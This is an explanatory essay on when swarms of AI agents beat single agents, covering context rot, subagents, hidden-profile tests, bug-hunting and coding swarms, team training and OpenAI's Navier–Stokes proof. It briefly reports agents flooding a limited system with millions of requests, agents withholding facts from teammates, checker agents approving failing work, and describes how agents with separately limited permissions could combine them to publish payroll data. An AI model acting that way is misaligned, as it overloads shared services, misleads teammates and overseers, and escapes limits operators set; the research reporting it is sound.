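AI models tend to do worse as their input grows, which researchers call "context rot". Nelson Liu and colleagues found in 2024 that models were best at using facts near the beginning or end of a long input. Accuracy fell by more than 30 percent when the relevant fact was in the middle, according to *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026). The same paper reports that all 18 models the company Chroma tested in 2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did worse on longer inputs.

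A good model can lose only a little accuracy when its context gets longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models on questions about documents, with 32,000 and then 128,000 tokens of context. DeepSeek V3.1, the most accurate at the longer length, fell from 95.5 to 90.5 percent. Other models made things up much more often with the longer context. GLM 4.5 Air made up answers about things that weren't in the documents 3.4 percent of the time at the shorter length and 12.4 percent at the longer one. One model showed no decline.

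Extra reasoning helps a little. *CL-bench* (2026), which tests how well models learn from material in their context, found that every model did worse as the context grew, however much it reasoned. With up to 4,000 tokens of context, extra reasoning often made almost no difference. In longer contexts, more models benefited.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) found that five small open models performed worse on long inputs because of competing statements in the text, whereas most explanations attribute the loss to length itself. Adding 32,000 tokens of neutral text to one model's input did no harm. A competing statement might, for example, give a different code for locker 12 when the model has to find the right one. One such statement made the loss in performance between 9 and 110 times as large, and more of them made it worse. Over 126,473 trials, the amount of attention that the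 right evidence received explained 35 to 58 percent of the variation in the loss, while length explained only 2 to 8 percent.

These models had at most 3 billion parameters, and looking up a stated fact is easier than most work, so larger models on harder tasks may behave differently. But if the finding holds for them, a single context window is poorly suited to a security audit. The audit would fill it with dozens of similarly named functions, several versions of the same file and abandoned guesses, all of which would make the relevant evidence harder to find.

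### Separate windows, or one instance with notes?

An agent can keep this clutter out of its own context by starting subagents, agents that each do one task for it and send back the result. Anthropic says that each subagent in Claude Code, its programming agent, has its own context window, instructions, tools and permissions. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* gives the example of an agent adding a feature to a large program that needs to know how an existing service handles logins. A subagent can read the relevant files and return only the answer.

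Suppose a lead agent starts 20 subagents, each of which reads 100,000 tokens and returns a report of 1,000. Together the subagents read 2 million tokens, but the lead reads only 20,000. Each report therefore leaves out 99 percent of what the subagent read. If a security flaw depends on two lines in files read by different subagents, each subagent may judge its own line harmless and not mention it.

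A single instance could try to do the same by keeping notes. In each round, it would read 100,000 tokens, write 1,000 tokens of notes to a file, clear its context and read the notes before going on. After 20 rounds it would have the same 20,000 tokens of notes as the lead agent. Strictly speaking, each clearing starts a new instance, but only one runs at a time.

The best evidence that this works is the ledger experiment in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, where a relay of fresh instances with short notes beat one long context. On memory alone, the note-taker should therefore gain about as much as the team. It might do better, because it could use its notes on the third file when reading the seven-hundredth. But a mistake in its early notes could mislead it in every later round, whereas subagents that never see each other's reports can't pass on mistakes this way. The note-taker would also take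 about 20 times as long. A direct comparison on a matched budget would show which of these effects is larger, but nobody seems to have published one.

### Anthropic's research system

The best-known claim that a team of agents beats a single agent comes from Anthropic's June 2025 post *How we built our multi agent research system*. The system answers research questions by searching the web. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4 plans the work and assigns parts of it to subagents running Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model. On Anthropic's internal test, this team outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2 percent. If that is a relative gain, the team would score about 76 where a single agent scored 40.

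One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The team divided the companies among its subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched one step at a time and failed. This task is close to ideal for separate context windows because each company's directors can be looked up independently, and hundreds of similar names in one context would interfere with each other.

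But the team also had a much larger token budget. Anthropic's agents typically use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, according to the passages quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Deploys Multiple Claude Agents for 'Research' Tool*. A team therefore uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. According to the post, such systems succeed "mainly" because they use enough tokens on the problem.

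Anthropic supports that explanation with an analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. The number of tokens used explained 80 percent of the variation in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the figure to 95 percent. This doesn't show that tokens account for 80 percent of the team's 90.2 percent gain, because that gain was measured on a different test and the analysis found only a correlation. Tokens also don't explain everything, since upgrading from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did.

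Separate windows may still matter despite the finding about tokens. An agent with a full window can't usefully use another million tokens in it, so the extra windows may have let the team make good use of its tokens. The post again lacks a comparison with one agent that has the same total number of tokens and a file of notes. Without that comparison, the 90.2 percent shows that the whole system was useful, but not that the work required several agents at once. Usefulness may be enough for people who build such systems. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that the post had ended his scepticism about running several prompts in parallel.

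### Later advice to use fewer subagents

In 2025 Anthropic warned that teams of agents were a poor fit for jobs in which every agent needs the same context or depends heavily on the others, which it said included most programming. Eight months later, Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described how 16 agents had written a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a processor can run. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could build the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

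The agents needed nearly 2,000 sessions, about 125 each, at a total cost of $20,000. No context window could have held that much work, so the shared code must have carried much of it from one session to the next. This makes the compiler a good example of external memory. It is weaker evidence that running 16 agents at once helps, because one agent working through the same sessions one after another might have produced a similar compiler, though much later.

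By October 2026 Anthropic was advising many of its business customers to remove subagents. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) reports that in several customers' systems, a single agent with "skills", sets of instructions it loads only when it needs them, often did better work than a team of subagents or one agent with a giant prompt. The single agent was often cheaper and faster too, and one customer measured roughly twice the speed of its earlier multi-agent system, according to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026). The customers are anonymous, so outsiders can't check how well the comparisons were matched.

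Many of these companies had built one subagent per department, for example one for invoices and another for returns. When a customer had a question about both, details were lost because each handover between subagents was only a summary. Each department also tested its own subagent, but nobody measured the overall result. Newer models no longer needed much of this structure.

Skills keep a context short by loading instructions only when they're needed, so the advice doesn't contradict the evidence on context rot. But they don't reduce clutter from the material an agent has to read. Anthropic still recommends subagents when an overfull context measurably hurts one agent's performance, or when several tasks can run in parallel in context windows that can be discarded afterwards.

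### When can messages add information?

So far the single instance could in principle have read everything the team read. Sometimes, though, each agent has evidence that the others lack. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi states a condition for when messages between agents can help in such a case. Let Y be the right answer, S the evidence that every agent has, and X₁ to X_K the private evidence of each of K agents. Let H be the full record of their messages. Proposition 3.1 says that

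if I(Y; X₁, …, X_K | S) = 0, then I(Y; H | S) = 0.

The first expression measures how much information the agents' combined private evidence gives about the answer beyond what S gives. If this is zero, their messages also add no information beyond S, whatever rules the agents follow when they talk. This follows from the data processing inequality, because the agents build their messages only from S, their private evidence and random choices unrelated to the answer.

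The condition holds automatically when every agent receives the same prompt, as in most of the debate experiments. The best possible reader of the prompt would then learn nothing from the discussion. But real models can improve with more computation on the same text, and discussion is one way to provide it, so the proposition doesn't prove that debate must do worse than a vote that uses the same amount of computation. The proposition also doesn't cover outside feedback, such as test results that show whether a repair works.

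The private evidence has to be judged as a whole, because pieces that are useless separately can be decisive together. Suppose three agents each toss a fair coin in secret and write down 1 for heads or 0 for tails. The answer is the exclusive-or of the three bits, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1 and otherwise 0. If the first agent has a 1, four cases are equally likely:

| First bit | Second bit | Third bit | Answer |
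|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The answer is 1 in half of these cases, so the first agent can only guess and will be right half the time. Learning the second bit doesn't improve its odds, because the answer still depends entirely on the third. An agent with all three bits is always right.

Voting without communication is useless here, because a thousand copies that each knew one bit would be guessing, and so would their majority. If the three agents share their bits, they solve the problem with certainty. The group then has a power that its members lack, and it comes from communication between agents with different evidence. But a single instance that received all three bits would also solve the problem, without any messages.

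### Agents that keep the decisive fact to themselves

Agents that hold the right evidence between them still have to mention it, believe it and combine it correctly. To test this in people, psychologists use "hidden profile" tasks, in which the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong choice.

For example, four people must hire either Ana or Ben. All four know the same three good things about Ana and one about Ben. Each also knows one good thing about Ben that the others don't. Each person therefore knows three good things about Ana and two about Ben, although together they know five about Ben. If they vote without talking, all four choose Ana. Their partial evidence misleads them, whereas in the coin problem it only left the agents guessing.

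Anthropic ran an experiment of this kind in which groups of four agents discussed two options in hiring, investment and property scenarios, and then each agent voted. Over 400 episodes per model, a majority chose the better option in about 85 percent of episodes when the agents ran on Mythos 5, and in 17 to 36 percent with the other models. A single agent that had all the facts was right nearly every time.

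If the four agents had voted by tossing coins, the better option would have won at least three votes in 31 percent of episodes. Even after discussion, most of the models were close to that level or below it. With 400 episodes, chance can't explain the gap between them and Mythos 5. Anthropic found that performance rose with the models' intelligence, but Azhar and Warren point out in *Why one AI is better than four* (2026) that nobody knows why Mythos 5 did so much better than the rest.

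The failures resemble those of human groups, whose members often don't volunteer what only they know, or don't press it once the others seem to agree. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own hidden-profile test, with an open model, had even worse results. Agents that debated with the evidence divided among them beat a group of independent samples that used less compute, but they scored below chance on four-choice questions and did worse than control agents whose messages had mismatched content.

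Even the Mythos 5 groups did about 15 percentage points worse when the facts were divided, so an engineer who can put all the facts into one context should do so. Separate memories are worth that loss when the facts don't fit in one context, or when the people who hold them won't let a single agent see them all.

### What comes from access, and what from numbers?

Agents in a swarm often have their own memories, machines, accounts and permissions. A group's ability may come from these rather than from its size. To find out, it helps to ask what one instance could do with all the group's access.

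*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes agents that wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. When the agents shared one machine, it reached its limits at about 100 of them. More than half of the 100-agent runs exhausted the machine's memory, disk space or processing power, and someone had to stop or restart them. For a run with 1,000 agents, Anthropic gave each one its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with a share of real hardware. The larger team therefore had far more computing resources as well as more instances.

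One instance with a thousand machines would get part of the benefit. Suppose each of the thousand files takes ten minutes to compile and test, and an hour for an instance to read and assess. On one machine, the compiling and testing would take a week. That work needs only conventional programs, so a single instance could write a script to run it on all the machines at once, finishing in ten minutes. But the reading needs a model, so it would still take a thousand hours unless more instances shared it.

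Extra instances help even less when the bottleneck is a limit on requests. If a website allows each account 60 requests a minute, a hundred agents sharing one account can make only 60 a minute between them, while one agent with a hundred accounts can run a script that makes 6,000. According to Anthropic, requests from Claude Code's subagents count towards the same usage limits as the main conversation, so adding subagents doesn't raise those limits.

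In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up background programs that each sent 30 requests a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. A single agent could also send that many requests, since one of these programs would do so in about 22 hours and one agent could start dozens of them.

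Permissions work differently, because operators often divide them to limit what each agent can do. Suppose one agent can read a company's payroll and another can publish pages on its website. Neither can publish the payroll alone, but together they can if the first sends the data to the second. A single instance with both permissions could publish it without any messages. The pair's power comes from its combined access, although an operator who checked each agent separately could easily overlook that power.

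Having many copies matters most when several places need judgement at the same moment. One example is ten simultaneous phone calls with people who will hang up after a few seconds of silence. A script can dial all ten numbers but can't hold the conversations. Speech needs only three or four tokens a second, so a chip that generates 40 could just about keep up with all ten callers. If all the calls shared one context, though, the model might confuse one caller's details with another's. Giving each caller a separate context solves that problem, and it also means that ten instances of the model are running, even though they share a chip.

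Giving one instance all the tools can also make it worse at its job. Tool descriptions take up space in the context window, and Anthropic lists trouble choosing the right tool as one of its remaining reasons to use subagents. A search function that lets the agent load a tool's description when it needs it solves part of this problem. A fair comparison between one instance and a swarm would include such a function, since an agent that starts with a thousand tool descriptions in its context may fail because of the clutter rather than because it is alone.

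## When does coordination help, and when does it get in the way?

Agents that coordinate can avoid repeating each other's work and pass on what they learn. But they also use tokens on messages, wait for one another and overwrite each other's files. Whether coordination helps overall depends heavily on the job, as two experiments Anthropic published in August 2026 illustrate.

### Looking for flaws with a shared forum

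In the first experiment, Anthropic asked 45 agents to find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all were given the same prompt. The agents could post on a shared forum, and they reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic sent independent agents to different sections of the code, one of its usual ways of searching open-source software.

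With Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws in 27 million tokens, and the independent agents found 21 in 6.5 million. That is 9.9 flaws per million tokens for the swarm and 3.2 for the independent agents, so the swarm looks about three times as efficient. The model mattered at least as much as the forum, since a coordinating swarm on Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

However, the independent agents had instructions to concentrate on each program's core directories, which hold its main code, while the swarm could look anywhere. About half of the flaws the swarm found were outside those directories. Excluding them cuts the swarm's rate to about 4.9 per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable on that basis. Because the independent agents found only 21 flaws, their underlying rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 5 per million.

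The lower figure may understate how well the swarm did, because it still includes the tokens that the agents spent outside the core directories. But the higher figure doesn't show that the forum helped. The swarm was free to search wherever flaws were easiest to find, and independent agents with the same freedom might have done just as well. Or, since copies tend to make similar choices, they might all have searched the same easy places, in which case the forum helped by spreading them out. An experimenter could test this by running 45 agents that are free to search anywhere but have no forum.

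The independent agents found only 21 flaws, and the swarm also found 12 of them, or 57 percent. Anthropic describes the methods as largely complementary, but the independent agents added just nine flaws to the swarm's list, using about 6.5 million tokens, or 720,000 per added flaw. The swarm was still finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate when it stopped, so with another 6.5 million tokens it might have found about 60 more.

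The overlap also helps estimate how many flaws remain, much as biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing some, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. If the swarm found 57 percent of the flaws that another search found in the core directories, its 133 or so flaws there may be about 57 percent of the total, which would be roughly 230. The two searches together found about 140, which would leave about 90. The true total is probably higher than 230, because two groups running on the same model will tend to notice the same flaws.

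During the run, the swarm's agents built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Anthropic expects such coordination to beat uncoordinated search in future. But agents that can communicate don't always coordinate. In another Anthropic experiment, agents building ray tracers or compilers ran into similar failures, although they could have warned each other.

### Building one program together

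Bug-hunting needs little teamwork, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the other agents' work. Agents that write one program together depend on each other much more. In its second experiment, Anthropic told swarms of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a text-based open-world fantasy game that people could play in a web browser. The agents again had their own machines and a forum, and they kept the game's code in a shared repository. To change the main version, an agent opened a pull request, a proposed change that takes effect only when someone merges it.

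All the games were bad. They didn't run at human speed, their interfaces were baffling and they were very hard to learn. Anthropic tried telling the agents which teams to form, and also tried making one agent the chief executive, but neither made much difference.

The models differed in how they worked together. With 80 agents, the swarms running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. For both models, the share merged fell steeply as the swarm grew. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests, but they did so by almost never working on the same files.

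Anthropic measured this with a code-sharing score. If an agent wrote 80 of the 100 lines in a file, it scores 20 percent for that file, because others wrote the other 20. Its overall score is the average across its files, with the most weight on those it mainly wrote. Only Sonnet 5, the newest model in the test, combined a high merge rate with a relatively high sharing score.

Merge rates measure how well agents avoid conflicts, not the quality of what they make. Private territories prevent conflicts and may be a sensible way to write a lot of software, but they don't make any agent responsible for how the parts fit together or whether the game is fun. The smallest swarm had 10 agents, so the results can't show whether one agent would have made a better game.

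A swarm at Cursor, a company that makes an AI programming tool, had a better-defined job. It had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, in the programming language Rust, using only the documentation. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) is the company's own account. Cursor ran an old and a new version of its swarm with the same models and time limit, and scored both on database tests it had held back. With the model Grok 4.5, the new swarm passed 80 percent of the tests after four hours. The old one got out of control, and Cursor had to pause it before its second hour.

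In the new swarm, planner agents repeatedly split the goal until each piece is small enough for a worker agent. Planners never write code and workers never plan, so a planner's context doesn't fill up with details, and a worker can use its whole context for one narrow job. Lin suspects that the swarm scales more because of this division of labor than because the agents work in parallel. If so, much of the benefit may not depend on running several agents at once.

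Cursor also replaced Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. An earlier swarm, which built a web browser, saved about 1,000 changes an hour at its peak, while the new one reaches about 1,000 a second. At that speed, Lin saw failures that are rare in human teams, such as two planners with no information about each other building the same concept in different ways.

Since both swarms used the same models, Cursor's redesign is the likely reason for the improvement. Anthropic found that the organisation of a swarm made little difference, but it changed only the prompts, whereas Cursor changed the software that the agents worked in. The models had also probably seen SQLite's public source code in training, which would have helped two planners come up with the same design. Cursor compared one swarm with another, so the test doesn't show that a swarm beats a single agent.

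### One agent for everyone, or one each?

The agents in these swarms all had the same goal. Agents that work for different people may have different goals, even if they share a budget or a calendar. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving several users with a team that had one agent per user. It tested five models on 77 scenarios in which the users' requests competed for a scarce resource.

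The scenarios came from four environments. In the first, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight token budget too small for all their jobs. In the second, four programmers each wanted a change merged before a deadline. In the third, a fully booked clinic had to move routine appointments to fit in urgent patients. In the fourth, a group ordered food or made a booking together.

The single agent did better in all four. The table gives the results for two of the models as a percentage of the best possible outcome. In these results, the team agents could send each other messages.

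| Environment | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic, each patient's facts in one call | 83% | 71% | 89% | 85% |
| Clinic, facts spread over several calls | 85% | 70% | 60% | 45% |

In the group orders and bookings, the single agent honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did.

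The teams failed in different ways in different environments. With the shared budget, many agents never did anything, especially in larger teams. Among Sonnet 5's agents, the share that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. In the merging task, the teams paid little attention to which changes were most valuable. For any two changes they merged, the more valuable one went first only 19 to 49 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for a random order and 97 to 100 percent for the single agent.

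Many of the group orders went wrong because of bad timing. A user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the message wasn't yet in that agent's context when it ordered. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed episodes with software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. With this change, 73 percent of Opus 5's failed episodes succeeded, compared with 46 percent when they were simply rerun. Letting only one agent place the order hardly helped, with 47 percent succeeding.

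With the shared budget, however, putting an extra agent in charge helped at every team size. When the leader had instructions to rank jobs by value, the team even beat the single agent with four or eight users, though not with sixteen. In the clinic, Opus 5's agents succeeded in 81 percent of cases when they couldn't message each other, but only 70 percent when they could. They had shared patient notes either way, so the messages may have added little that they needed.

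The single agent had an advantage because it held every request in one context and could act on all of them. The experiments therefore show the harm from dividing information and authority, and are weaker evidence about how many instances a job needs. Much of that harm looks avoidable. With stricter instructions about booking urgent patients, Opus 5's clinic team rose from 71 to 95 percent, above the single agent's 84 percent, although only the team received those instructions. But each environment needed its own fix, and people who send their agents to a shared website can't assume that anyone has provided one.

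### Training copies to work as a team

In most of these experiments, people tried to organise the agents with prompts or software. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argues that this won't last. People used to get better answers by telling a model to think step by step, until developers trained models to do so without being told. Training could likewise teach a model when to start other instances, how to divide a task among them, and not to start 50 agents for a simple task. Epoch AI expected large gains only on tasks that split into parts with little shared context. It believed most economically important tasks are like this, but called the exact share an open problem.

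Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, tried such training on small models. They used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make rewarded behaviour more likely. A team consisted of four copies of one model, with no leader and no assigned roles. Each copy worked on the task separately and could send or read messages whenever it chose. If at least one member found the right answer, the whole team received the reward

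R = 1 − 0.25 × (tokens used / tokens allowed),

and if none did, the reward was zero. A quick success therefore earned more than a slow one, but any success earned more than a failure. Eight teams tried each problem. The training then reinforced what the members of the better teams had written, including their messages, and discouraged what the members of the worse teams had written.

In the first task, each agent received a private number from 1 to 99, and the team had to submit all four numbers in order. Teams trained with a shared reward succeeded 93 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for teams trained to imitate successful teams and 13 percent for teams whose members were rewarded only for their own correct answers. Announcing a number helps only the other agents, so under individual rewards many agents learned to wait for their teammates' numbers and never sent their own.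 With a shared reward, about 80 percent of teams settled on having every agent announce its number once. So, at least in a simple case, training can correct the habit of withholding facts seen in Anthropic's hidden-profile experiment.

The second task was a search in which no agent had private information. Each agent explored its own copy of a branching maze with 27 end rooms, one of which was the exit, and the team won as soon as any member reached the exit. A complete search could take 780 moves, usually too many for a single agent. Jha and colleagues compared the team with a set of copies that had trained alone and searched without communicating. Both groups had the same number of training attempts and the same token allowance per agent, controls that most studies of teams lack.

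Six communicating agents beat six independent ones by about seven percentage points. With four agents, the lead was too small to rule out chance. Removing messages lowered the four-agent team's success by 19 points. Agents with messages repeated about half as much of each other's exploration as agents without them.

This is some of the clearest evidence that communication gives copies an advantage that numbers alone don't. But the maze made repeated work likely, because every agent saw the doors in the same order, and copies with the same habits tend to try the same door first. Shuffling the doors differently for each agent might have removed much of the repetition without any communication. As the groups grew, the independent copies also came close to finding the exit every time, so the main benefit of communicating was that fewer agents were needed.

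A larger team makes it harder to pool numbers but easier to find the exit. Suppose each of the other agents' numbers reaches a given agent correctly with probability q. In a team of N, that agent has all N numbers with probability q^(N−1). If q is 95 percent, going from four agents to sixteen lowers that chance from 86 to 46 percent. The search works like repeated sampling, because one success is enough. If each independent agent has a 30 percent chance of finding the exit, going from four agents to sixteen raises the group's chance from 76 to 99.7 percent. Jha and colleagues found that pooling did get harder in practice: their agents, trained in teams of four, could still pool numbers in teams of eight far more often than the imitators could, but every method struggled with sixteen.

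Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) gives instructions for a version of the number-sorting experiment that takes about five hours and costs roughly $50. oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, reports that the success rate of four copies of a model with 0.6 billion parameters rose from 6.6 to 82.3 percent over 75 rounds of training, while the tokens used per team fell from about 13,000 to 8,000. An untrained team that had eight tries at each problem succeeded 37.5 percent of the time and used about 103,000 tokens, roughly thirteen times as many as the trained team, not counting training.

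The task would be trivial for one instance that had all four numbers, so the model was mainly learning to share information. That skill is in the weights, so every copy has it, but it is useful only when there are other copies to work with. It is still unclear how far such training will generalize. Jha and colleagues used two simple tasks and trained each version only once. In the maze, the swarm had no significant advantage unless it began with demonstrations of how to explore.

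### What predicts a gain?

Most people who build a swarm will use off-the-shelf models, and would like to know in advance whether a swarm suits the job. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, giving each design the same tools, prompts and computing budget. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that worked separately, agents that reported to a coordinator, agents that talked as equals, and a mixture of the last two. The six sets of tasks were web research, financial analysis, planning in a game, office work, repairing software and working at a command line.

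The largest gain was in financial analysis, where a team with a coordinator scored 80.8 percent higher than a single agent. This is a relative gain, like a rise from 30 to 54. Agents that talked as equals did 9.2 percent better at web research. In the planning game, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent.

The difference is what we would expect from the critical path. An analyst can look up a company's revenue, debts and competitors separately and combine them at the end. In a plan, each step changes what is possible in the next, so agents that work on different steps at once have to rely on guesses. Complexity alone didn't make coordination helpful. Coordination tended to hurt performance on office tasks with 16 tools, because splitting a fixed token budget among several agents left each with too few tokens to handle the tools.

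Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents usually made results worse once a single agent could complete more than about 45 percent of a task set. A strong agent leaves less room for improvement, while the overhead of coordination stays the same. In a later version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim, Gu and colleagues report that this threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 94 percent of the cases they checked on two programming benchmarks. They call it a practical rule, not a universal principle.

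Part of the pattern could be a statistical artifact. A lucky run by a single agent raises its score and shrinks the team's apparent gain, so high scores and small gains will tend to occur together even if nothing else connects them. But a separate test points in the same direction. *TeamBench* (2026) tested 13 models under a strict division of roles and found that teams rarely beat single agents on average and that their gains depended strongly on how well the model did alone.

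The 45 percent threshold is compatible with Anthropic's finding that a newer model was better at sharing code. Better models may work together better while needing teammates for fewer of the tasks in a fixed test. People then give them harder tasks, on which a single agent may again score below the threshold.

Whether coordination helps also depends on whether someone can catch mistakes before others build on them. According to Kim and colleagues, agents that worked separately amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, and a coordinator that checked their work kept this to 4.4. But in *TeamBench*, the agents responsible for checking accepted many submissions that failed. A swarm is therefore a safer choice for a job with a reliable outside test, such as running a program to see whether an attack works, than for one in which agents judge each other's work.

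Even a job that suits a team of agents has a best team size. For building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in a team of about eight. In larger teams, each agent used more tokens and the total kept rising. Token use doesn't measure quality, so a larger team may still be worth the extra tokens when time is short.

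By these standards, searching a thousand files for flaws is close to ideal for a swarm. The files are easy to divide among agents, a single agent will miss many flaws, and a test can confirm each find. Repairing one flaw that affects fifty of those files is much less suitable, because every change limits the others and a mistake in one file can break the rest. Such features are more useful for choosing a design than for predicting how much it will help. The statistical model that Kim and colleagues built from them correctly predicted the best of the five designs in 87 percent of new cases, but explained only 37 percent of the variation in performance.

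## What happens when thousands of instances are used?

Most of the controlled comparisons between swarms and single agents involved fewer than a hundred agents. AI companies have since run swarms of a thousand or more, and in September 2026 one of these swarms solved a famous problem in mathematics. Such runs show what a large swarm can do, but it is much harder to tell how much its size mattered.

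### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Engineers and weather forecasters rely on them, but for about 90 years mathematicians did not know whether the equations can break down. They would break down if the speed of a fluid that starts out moving smoothly in three dimensions could grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars.

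The answer is yes, as OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on September 8. In the proof, a smooth force acting on a fluid at rest creates a vortex that spirals inward. The centre of the vortex shrinks and speeds up without limit, although its energy stays finite. OpenAI also published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

The effort began on September 1, after OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium problems. They were training a new model that was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and they set it to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. They worked in groups and could message others in their group. Some groups tried to prove that a fluid always stays smooth, and others that it can break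 down.

The researchers stepped in several times. After about 50 hours of work, nearly 100 agents solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. The researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler proof. They used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to other groups. The OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compared this to "a bumblebee cross-pollinating across different groups", according to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026). Partway through, the researchers also switched the agents to a version of the model with more training.

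The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents working at once. It succeeded 88 hours after the first agents started, and GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean and check it.

### A hundred years of work in 88 hours

Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours do 880,000 agent-hours of work, which would take one agent about 100 years. This estimate may be too high, because some agents joined late. But the swarm wrote about 130 billion tokens on the problem, and at 40 tokens a second, one instance would need 103 years to write that many.

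The agents sent each other 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote. Each agent sent about three messages an hour on average, so the agents spent most of their effort on their own work. The messages can still be important, since a short one can save another agent days of work on a hopeless approach.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost of the computation at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes alone would cost $6.5 million. OpenAI's costs for the unreleased model may be quite different.

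One agent would need about a century to repeat everything the swarm did, but it might find the proof much sooner, because the swarm explored many approaches that led nowhere and probably did some of the work several times over. OpenAI did not report how far a single instance of the new model got, or how 10,000 instances would have done without exchanging messages. So we can't tell from this case whether the proof needed a swarm or a much smaller group running on the same model would have found it a little later.

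The Euler result suggests that much of the success was due to the model. That problem had also been open for a long time, and solving it took about 5,000 agent-hours, or seven months of work for one agent. OpenAI also tried the swarm on the other open Millennium problems, and its announcement reported no solutions. But the researchers moved agents off those problems early, so the lack of reported solutions is weak evidence about what a swarm could have done with more time.

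The agents also benefited from human ideas. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, had developed a way to build a breakdown from an infinite series of layers. Each layer is a well-behaved solution to the equations, but together they make the fluid's speed grow without limit. The prize problem requires a smooth force, however, and the combined force in their construction was not smooth. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's work relied heavily on theirs, so the agents did not have to invent the whole strategy.

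### The dispute over a mathematician's data

The rumour that prompted OpenAI's effort was about the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. They had spent about a year applying Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach with the help of AI models, and had solved a version of the Euler problem by August 2026, according to Scientific American. They announced their result about 12 hours before OpenAI did.

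Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's models, among others. In a statement, Buckmaster appeared to suggest that OpenAI's researchers or agents had gained access to the pair's work and benefited from it. OpenAI denies this, stating that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. But it could not rule out that its models had improved through training on "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products, including Codex. OpenAI considers this unlikely and notes that the two Euler results are different. Only Buckmaster and Alpöge's version includes an outside force.

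For mathematicians, the dispute is about credit and whether they can safely use a company's tools for unpublished research, as Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points out. The dispute also affects what the case can tell us about swarms, because if training had given the model part of the idea, a single instance would have started with it, just as all 10,000 would have.

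### A thousand agents and an old theorem

Anthropic's work on Fermat's Last Theorem allows a rough comparison between a large swarm and a smaller one. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995, and the agents had to write one in Lean. In September 2026, Anthropic published a version that had taken a researcher and dozens of agents 11 days. A later team of 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours, about nine times as fast, according to Martin. It used about 2 billion output tokens, a third as many as the earlier team, and its proof was one-seventh as long.

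One agent led the larger team, and the other 999 were helpers. They used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. A shared record of this kind seems to be necessary, because the smaller team's early attempts failed when agents lost track of what the others had done. Those agents worked together effectively only after moving to a platform that kept a map of which statements still needed proofs.

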